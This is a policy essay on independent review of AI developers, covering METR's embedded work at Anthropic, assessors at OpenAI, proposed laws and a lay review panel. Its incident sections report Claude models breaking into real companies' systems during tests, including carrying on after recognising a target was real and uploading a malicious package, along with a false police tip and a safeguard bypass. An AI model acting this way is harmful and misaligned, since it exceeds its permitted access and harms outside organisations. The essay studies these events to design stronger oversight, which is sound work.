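In January 2025, on the new administration's first day, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board had been investigating how Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks. Since every committee lost its members, the dismissals are poor evidence that anyone wanted to punish these particular experts. But future members will know that they can be dismissed in the middle of an investigation. Grand jurors are safer, at least formally, because they answer to a court and not to the prosecutor's department.

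### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The most ambitious outside review of an AI company so far is under way at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The reviewer is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories.

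Earlier terms were more restrictive. In September METR (2026) published an assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, after Anthropic had been free to review and edit the text. The assessment relied mainly on what the company told METR, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

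The first major result under the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

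Access clearly mattered here. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR could read, and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An outsider who had read only the public version would have had no reason to suspect that the speed-up might be so close to two, or above it.

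The public still can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. That is far better than a silent deletion, but readers have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows, as would a lay panel that received only the public report.

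### Whether METR is captured

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It says donors fund most of its work and that it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced models. But AI companies do give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. METR can't do its work without these tokens and the companies' permission.

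The best evidence of pressure comes from METR itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public being told, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced this design and made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a member of the public might well have wanted them.

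*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some people at METR have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with ties this close to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

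The ties are a weakness, but METR's record doesn't fit the conclusion that it has been captured. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to revise the text. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A reviewer that existed to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to have published either finding. METR looks much more dependent than captured. The danger is that the dependence lasts for years and the habit of leaving out small criticisms grows. Outsiders could not detect those omissions from the published reports.

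Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, government staff who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges objects that bank examiners have a regulator's power behind them. Even with that power, examiners have had trouble with capture. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had missed the risks behind the financial crisis, and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. One staff member told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks. The banks did not pay these examiners, so METR's refusal of company money can't by itself protect it from capture.

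Some of the other reviewers have more direct business ties. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. But one of its evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and to sell services built on it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing that business, but its consultants would have a reason not to embarrass a partner. Anthropic's third evaluator, SecureBio, specialises in biological risks.

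### Assessors at OpenAI and auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

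Having four assessors reduces the harm if one of them goes easy on the company. But they may not be fully independent of one another, because they draw on the same small field of researchers and METR also works inside Anthropic. Goodfire has taken investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which creates a temptation to be harsh on OpenAI. None of this is evidence of misconduct, but it shows how hard it is to find people who understand these systems and have no stake in the companies that build them.

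In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that includes a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes a meeting with officials from the administration's AI task force, after which the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

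Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor with a reputation for being strict may find fewer clients. The Gujarat auditors at least had to follow a standard list of measurements, whereas an AI auditor and its client may have to agree on what to examine. One cheap improvement would be for the six companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

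### Reviewers with the law behind them

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals in the US Congress that would give reviewers a basis in law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the closest any of the three comes to a grand jury's power over charges. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

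None of these is law yet, and the details of appointment and pay could still change. Those details matter most for private verification organisations, which would check developers' compliance on the government's behalf. If a developer could pick and pay its verifier, the verifier would have an incentive to be lenient even with a government licence, as Gujarat's certified auditors did. Government evaluators would avoid that problem, but they could be dismissed during an investigation, as the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board were, unless the law protected them.

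The European Commission already has powers of this kind, and since August 2026 it has been able to use them to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets, but companies cannot veto its findings.

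These powers are new and the Commission has barely used them. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing models before release. If they are right, the Commission could have trouble applying its powers to a company's decisions before release, when those decisions would be easiest to change.

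| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it sees | Who can redact or delay | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from companies | Internal tools and data, much as the company's own risk staff do | Anthropic can redact within set categories | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no company money; for the others it depends on their agreements | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay | No |
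| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company, as the client | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No |
| Reviewers in the three US proposals | The government, or possibly developers in the case of private verifiers | Taxpayers for officials; open for private verifiers | Test results, and daily work inside companies under the SAFE AI Act | For Congress to settle | Yes, the government could block a model |
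| European Commission | EU institutions | Taxpayers | Documents and models it can demand by law | No company veto, but trade secrets stay confidential | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |

Premise 3 therefore holds for the arrangements that companies have made voluntarily. Their reviewers rely on them for access and evidence, and the companies control most of the levers in the earlier checklist. The premise doesn't hold in general, because the Commission can act without a company's invitation. A lay panel's independence would depend mainly on whether a law or a company created it.

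### Why it might be better to leave the work to experts

Everyone in the table is an expert or employs experts. There is a good case for keeping it that way, and the Gujarat trial supports it. The researchers kept using professional auditors but changed who chose, paid and checked them, and most of the false reports disappeared. If the problem with AI review is that companies control the reviewers, fixing that directly would be simpler than adding a panel of people who know less.

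Experts also find things that lay people would miss. METR had to know which of Anthropic's indicators to use, and how, to work out that the speed-up was close to twofold. It can come back in six months and compare the new figures with the old ones, whereas members of a lay panel would leave at the end of their term, as California's civil grand jurors do.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Some of the evidence could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and the risk of a leak grows with each new group that sees it. Grand jurors also keep secrets, but their secrets are rarely useful to a foreign intelligence service. If the panel saw only summaries to avoid this risk, it could not test them. It might then endorse whatever the experts or the company had concluded, as San Francisco's jury endorsed the mayor's launch of Copilot. That would be worse than expert review alone, because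 the public would think somebody independent had checked their conclusions.

These points rule out replacing experts with a lay panel, but they are weaker against a panel that works alongside experts, because experts often have to answer questions that their expertise doesn't settle.

### What people chosen by lot would add

For example, METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. Whether the models crossed it is a technical question, and METR was right to leave it uncertain. What a company owes the public in that position is a question about norms, which suits lay people better. They could judge whether it should announce the possibility at once, slow down, or wait until it is sure. The experts who know most about the evidence also tend to know the people at the company.

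Lay members would also be harder to capture. A court would pick them by lot to serve once, so they could ask why one developer reports less than another without worrying about whether the company would invite them back. A company could still flatter members, offer them jobs afterwards or influence whoever runs the sessions, since organisers can steer a jury, as they did in Brussels. But it would have to start again with every new panel, while an evaluator's friendships with the company's staff build up over years.

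The panel would still depend heavily on experts for its facts, so it should use more than one source. A court or public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to cases by lot and pay them from a levy on developers. A second team with enough access to the model could repeat a random share of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare and that repeating one may require the model's weights. The levy would therefore have to cover secure facilities for the weights as well as the evaluators' fees.

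Redactions limit what a panel can know, so they need their own rule. At present Anthropic and OpenAI judge their own claims to confidentiality. A judge with a technical adviser could rule on those claims instead, and could let the panel use a secure room to see material withheld from the public. Where even that would be too dangerous, the evaluators could tell the panel whether the missing evidence would change their answer, and in which direction. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss is a partial example.

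Even with independent evaluators and honest redactions, the panel would be as powerless as Axon's experts were if the company could go ahead without it or delete the model before anyone had repeated the tests. The panel would therefore also need legal powers to delay a release and to have evidence preserved.

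## A lay panel for AI tested on an incident and a release decision

The sceptical argument is that a lay panel on AI would approve almost everything and give decisions unearned legitimacy. Testing that prediction requires a panel with stated powers and real decisions for it to review. Two disputes from 2026 are public in enough detail to use. One concerns how Anthropic handled unauthorised actions by its Claude models, and the other a US government order that took Claude Fable away from its users.

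### What people have proposed

Carugati called for a citizen council for algorithms in 2020. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme, the People's AI Constitution Council. A constitution here is a document that sets out the values a developer trains its model to follow. A hundred people chosen by lot would get a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Developers could decline to use any of the three, but they would give up federal contracts that required one.

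The council would set values, which suits lay people, but it would depend heavily on one government office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. CAISI would help prepare the briefing and would analyse every candidate. It could also call the council back and suggest amendments. The council would never consider whether a company had handled an incident properly or whether an order against a company was justified.

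Citizens' assemblies could do that second kind of work by reviewing whether institutions had followed norms the public had set in advance. An assembly that only discusses and advises would still need a way to get the facts from a company that didn't want to share them.

### One possible design

The following design is only an illustration. It borrows safeguards from Japan, Hawaii, New York and Gujarat, and the exact numbers are arbitrary.

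A federal court draws 21 members by lot from the whole country, with alternates to fill any empty seat. Service is compulsory and paid, and lasts six months. The panel has its own lawyer, who attends every session and corrects legal mistakes without waiting to be asked. The court also assigns it technical staff, who are paid through a levy on developers. Anyone affected by a decision can bring a case, and so can any 11 members acting together. The panel can then order companies and agencies to preserve and hand over their records, with penalties for false answers.

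Two advocates argue each case, one for the decision under review and one against it. They get equal time and may each make up to 20 factual claims, which the technical staff check before the hearing. The members vote on a written question that states the norm they are applying, and 14 must agree to find that a company or agency broke that norm. The panel publishes the question, the vote and its reasons. The company or agency has 30 days to reply in writing.

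Emergency government orders need a separate rule because waiting for a hearing could defeat their purpose. Such an order takes effect at once but expires after seven days unless 11 panel members vote to keep it.

Congress would have to legislate for most of this. The binding parts would probably be challenged in court, because the Constitution provides for grand juries but not for lay panels on technology. Frazier's use of federal contracts suggests a milder way to get power over private firms, since a developer could agree to produce records in return for government business. This would work less well on a company the government already avoids. For example, Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court in June 2026, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

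### When Claude broke into real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm, Irregular, had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

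The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In all four of its runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and the model used captured credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. By September, after a search of 481 million transcripts, the count had risen to four incidents, all in the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (2026).

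The panel would decide whether Anthropic had acted properly, leaving specialists to explain why the models did this. For that decision it would need a norm. Suppose the norm required a developer to check that a test environment is sealed before running a model there without the usual safeguards and, within three days of finding out that the model had entered someone else's system, to tell the system's owners.

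Anthropic did well on the second part. It began its review on Thursday 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, and sent notices the following Monday, although it had trouble reaching one of the organisations. It did badly on the first part. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests would have helped. A panel could have reached both findings from the company's own post, even if nobody had argued the other side.

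Hearing from only one presenter would have affected the panel's view of the cause. In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it blamed the test set-up more than the models' own tendencies. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Members who heard only this in early August would probably have asked for better-sealed tests but no changes to the training.

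By 31 August Anthropic's explanation had changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed weak security around the tests, but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted the evidence so as to keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The post also said that Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could win by cheating. It now suspected that such flaws had contributed to the break-ins.

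The freeze took place months before the July post, so an opposing advocate with the power to demand records could have told the panel about it at a first hearing. Even without those records, the advocate could have made a case from public evidence. The July post quotes Mythos 5 reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this concern, partly because it took a system date in 2026 to show that the scene was staged. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

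There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding its real view in July. It promised to update its account and did so within five weeks. But a panel's approval in early August would have made the company's provisional explanation look like an independent finding. With a second advocate, the members would more likely have left the cause undecided and told the company to report back.

Speed is not much of an objection here, because Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and the panel could have taken several weeks. A long ban on testing would have been a mistake, because these tests show how dangerous a model is before its release. A better remedy would have been to let the tests resume once somebody outside both companies had confirmed that the environment was sealed. Anthropic had restarted the tests by the end of August, under new rules that require the evaluators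 to confirm this themselves.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Anthropic said it would publish one transcript, lightly redacted, but could not release others yet without putting the affected organisations at risk. Members would need the passages where the model discusses whether its target is real, which an ordinary reader can follow, but not those that show how to get into a company's database. The technical staff could remove the names and the attack code and confirm that they had left in everything relevant to the question.

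### The tip about an unsolved murder

A much smaller incident raises a clearer question about delay. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

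The panel would want to know when Anthropic found out about the tip, which the company's records would presumably show. If Anthropic discovered it on 5 October, it reported promptly but had monitored its model poorly. If it knew in August, its monitoring was adequate, but it would need to explain why it did not report the tip sooner.

A good written rule would make the case easier still. If a developer had to review any run on live websites within 30 days and notify those affected within three days of finding a problem, the police would have heard by day 33 at the latest. Notice on day 81 would break at least one of these limits, so the members could find a breach before anyone had established when the problem was discovered. Fining Anthropic under this rule would be unfair because it did not apply in July, but the panel could recommend it for the future and require the company to respond.

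How serious the case sounds depends on who describes it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions it found into four kinds, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and it rates the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. The police, quoted in Fortune, pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Both descriptions can be true, but panel members who had heard only the first might see no reason to hurry, while those who had heard the second would probably expect a phone call within days. An advocate for the people affected would therefore have to be present, and in this case could speak freely without exposing any weakness in the website.

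Calling 21 people together over one web form would be wasteful, so the panel could take all the cases in Anthropic's October report at once, including those in which Claude worked around a fee or an access token to reach data. If members received $300 a day, a two-day hearing would cost $12,600 in pay. A technical study as large as METR's at Anthropic would cost roughly $160,000 in staff time if each person costs $300,000 a year. These rates are assumptions, but they suggest that the panel should save technical investigations for cases where the records don't settle the facts.

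### The order that switched off Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence.

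On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

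The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is also one of its suppliers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Rozenshtein sets out the government's account of what happened next, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. It differs sharply from Anthropic's account.

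| Point in dispute | Government's version | Anthropic's version | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It made a cyber weapon usable | It exposed minor flaws that other public models could find | The same prompts, run on other models |
| Did officials try a milder course first? | They asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and the company refused | It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass | Messages and notes of calls from before the order |
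| Was the order proportionate? | It was a reluctant last resort | A narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users | A comparison with narrower measures, such as a new filter |

The panel might decide whether the evidence on 12 June justified cutting off all foreign users when narrower measures were possible. It should vote on each model separately, because the bypass concerned Fable's safeguards and is weak evidence about Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to chosen partners. Foreign access to Mythos could still have been a legitimate worry, because Anthropic says it is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

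The panel could reach opposite results on the same facts, depending on who presented them. If only Commerce presented, the members would hear that a trusted company had defeated the safeguards, that the result was a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to act. They would very likely confirm the order, and might not think to ask whether an older model could do the same. If only Anthropic presented, they would hear that the flaws were trivial and that the government had put nothing in writing. They would probably let the order expire without learning of the alleged refusal.

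With both advocates present, much of the dispute would depend on a test that the technical staff could run. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company ran its own test, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same exploit. The company had already made a similar claim about GPT-5.5 on the evening of the order, so seven days should be enough for an independent team with the Amazon report to check it.

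If the team confirmed Anthropic's results, the members would have good reason to let the restriction on Fable expire on 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted it. If the team instead found that other models could not match Fable's exploit, the members should keep the restriction until Anthropic fixed the fault.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the bypass was, but most of it comes from Anthropic, including the statement that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Officials could fairly reply that this was the fix they had wanted.

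On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick the 12 questions listed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Several are close to what a panel would ask, including whether other public models could do the same thing, when officials first raised their concern, whether they asked for a voluntary fix, and what it would take to end the restriction. A panel with power over records could force a department to answer, which a letter from four members of Congress can't do.

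Other questions in the letter concern the department's legal authority and belong in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that an AI company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply, because the user never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department's past opinions treated remote access to software as outside the export rules, and that a customer of Anthropic had already sued. But the firm thinks the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis. Whether the order was lawful and whether it was proportionate are separate questions, so the panel should judge only its proportionality.

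The technical staff could not come from CAISI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the order (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses such risks. A panel briefed by CAISI, as Frazier's council would be, could therefore be hearing from the body whose work it was supposed to check.

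Some of the government's evidence might be secret. The panel's lawyer and technical staff would need security clearance to examine it, but the members could decide most of the case without seeing any attack code. The members would need to know which models reproduced the result and how sure the staff were. Because they would have to trust the staff on this, a second team should repeat the test if the first team's answer would decide the vote.

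Votes cast for political reasons are harder to prevent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Some members might vote against the order because they disliked the administration, and others might support it because they disliked AI companies. Drawing members from the whole country would help. So would requiring 11 of 21 members to block the order, compared with the five who can block an indictment in a small grand jury. A wrong refusal could still expose the public to attacks, so the government should be able to try once more if it has new evidence and a judge agrees.

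An expert body might be a better way to make the first decision than a letter on a Friday evening. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, has published a proposal for a statutory AI security review agency. The agency would be better than a lay panel at judging how dangerous a bypass was. A panel could then review how much disruption the danger justified.

### How to catch a rubber stamp

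Worked examples can't show how real members would vote, but planted cases with a known and serious flaw could.

Let d again be the chance that the panel refuses a bad case. If it decides each case independently, the chance that it approves all of n planted cases is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest value of d that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sweep of approvals:

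d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a panel approves all 30 planted cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true detection rate is below about 10 per cent. A panel with a higher rate would have less than a one in 20 chance of approving them all.

| Planted cases, all approved | Upper limit on d, exact | Upper limit on d, from 3/n |
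|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Even five cases are informative, because a panel that catches half of all bad cases would approve five bad ones in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. Measuring a good panel precisely takes more cases. If a panel caught 24 of 30 bad cases, its estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent.

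A panel that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the organisers also need to plant sound cases. Matched pairs would work well. In one file, a government order is based on a bypass that gives users nothing they couldn't get from older models. The other file is identical except that the bypass lets users get an attack that no other model can produce. Members who vote the same way on both are not responding to the evidence that matters. To test for political bias, the organisers could keep the evidence the same and change which party's administration issued the order.

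The flaws should resemble those that real presenters might leave in. A planted incident report could attribute the incident to a faulty test environment while its appendix showed that the model had recognised a real target and carried on. The organisers should tell members at the start that some cases are tests, but neither members nor advocates should know which ones. A planted case could never imitate something as famous as the Fable order, so the results would be better evidence about routine cases than about political ones.

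Giving all 30 cases to one panel would also be a mistake, because its members might learn to spot the tests and the result would describe only those 21 people. Spreading the cases over several panels would better show how the institution performs, though an average could hide one very weak panel. At the rates assumed above, a one-day hearing costs $6,300 in members' pay, so 30 hearings would cost $189,000, excluding the cost of writing the files.

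The same method could directly test the effect of having a single presenter. Half of the panels would hear a flawed case from the reviewed body alone, and the other half would hear the same case from two advocates. With 30 hearings in each group, the organisers would very probably notice if the rate at which panels detected the flaw rose from 30 to 70 per cent, but they could easily miss a rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

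Publishing the scores would address the worry about unearned legitimacy. If a panel's decision to clear a company were published with a note that such panels had caught three of their last 30 planted flaws, few people would take the decision as proof that the company had behaved well.
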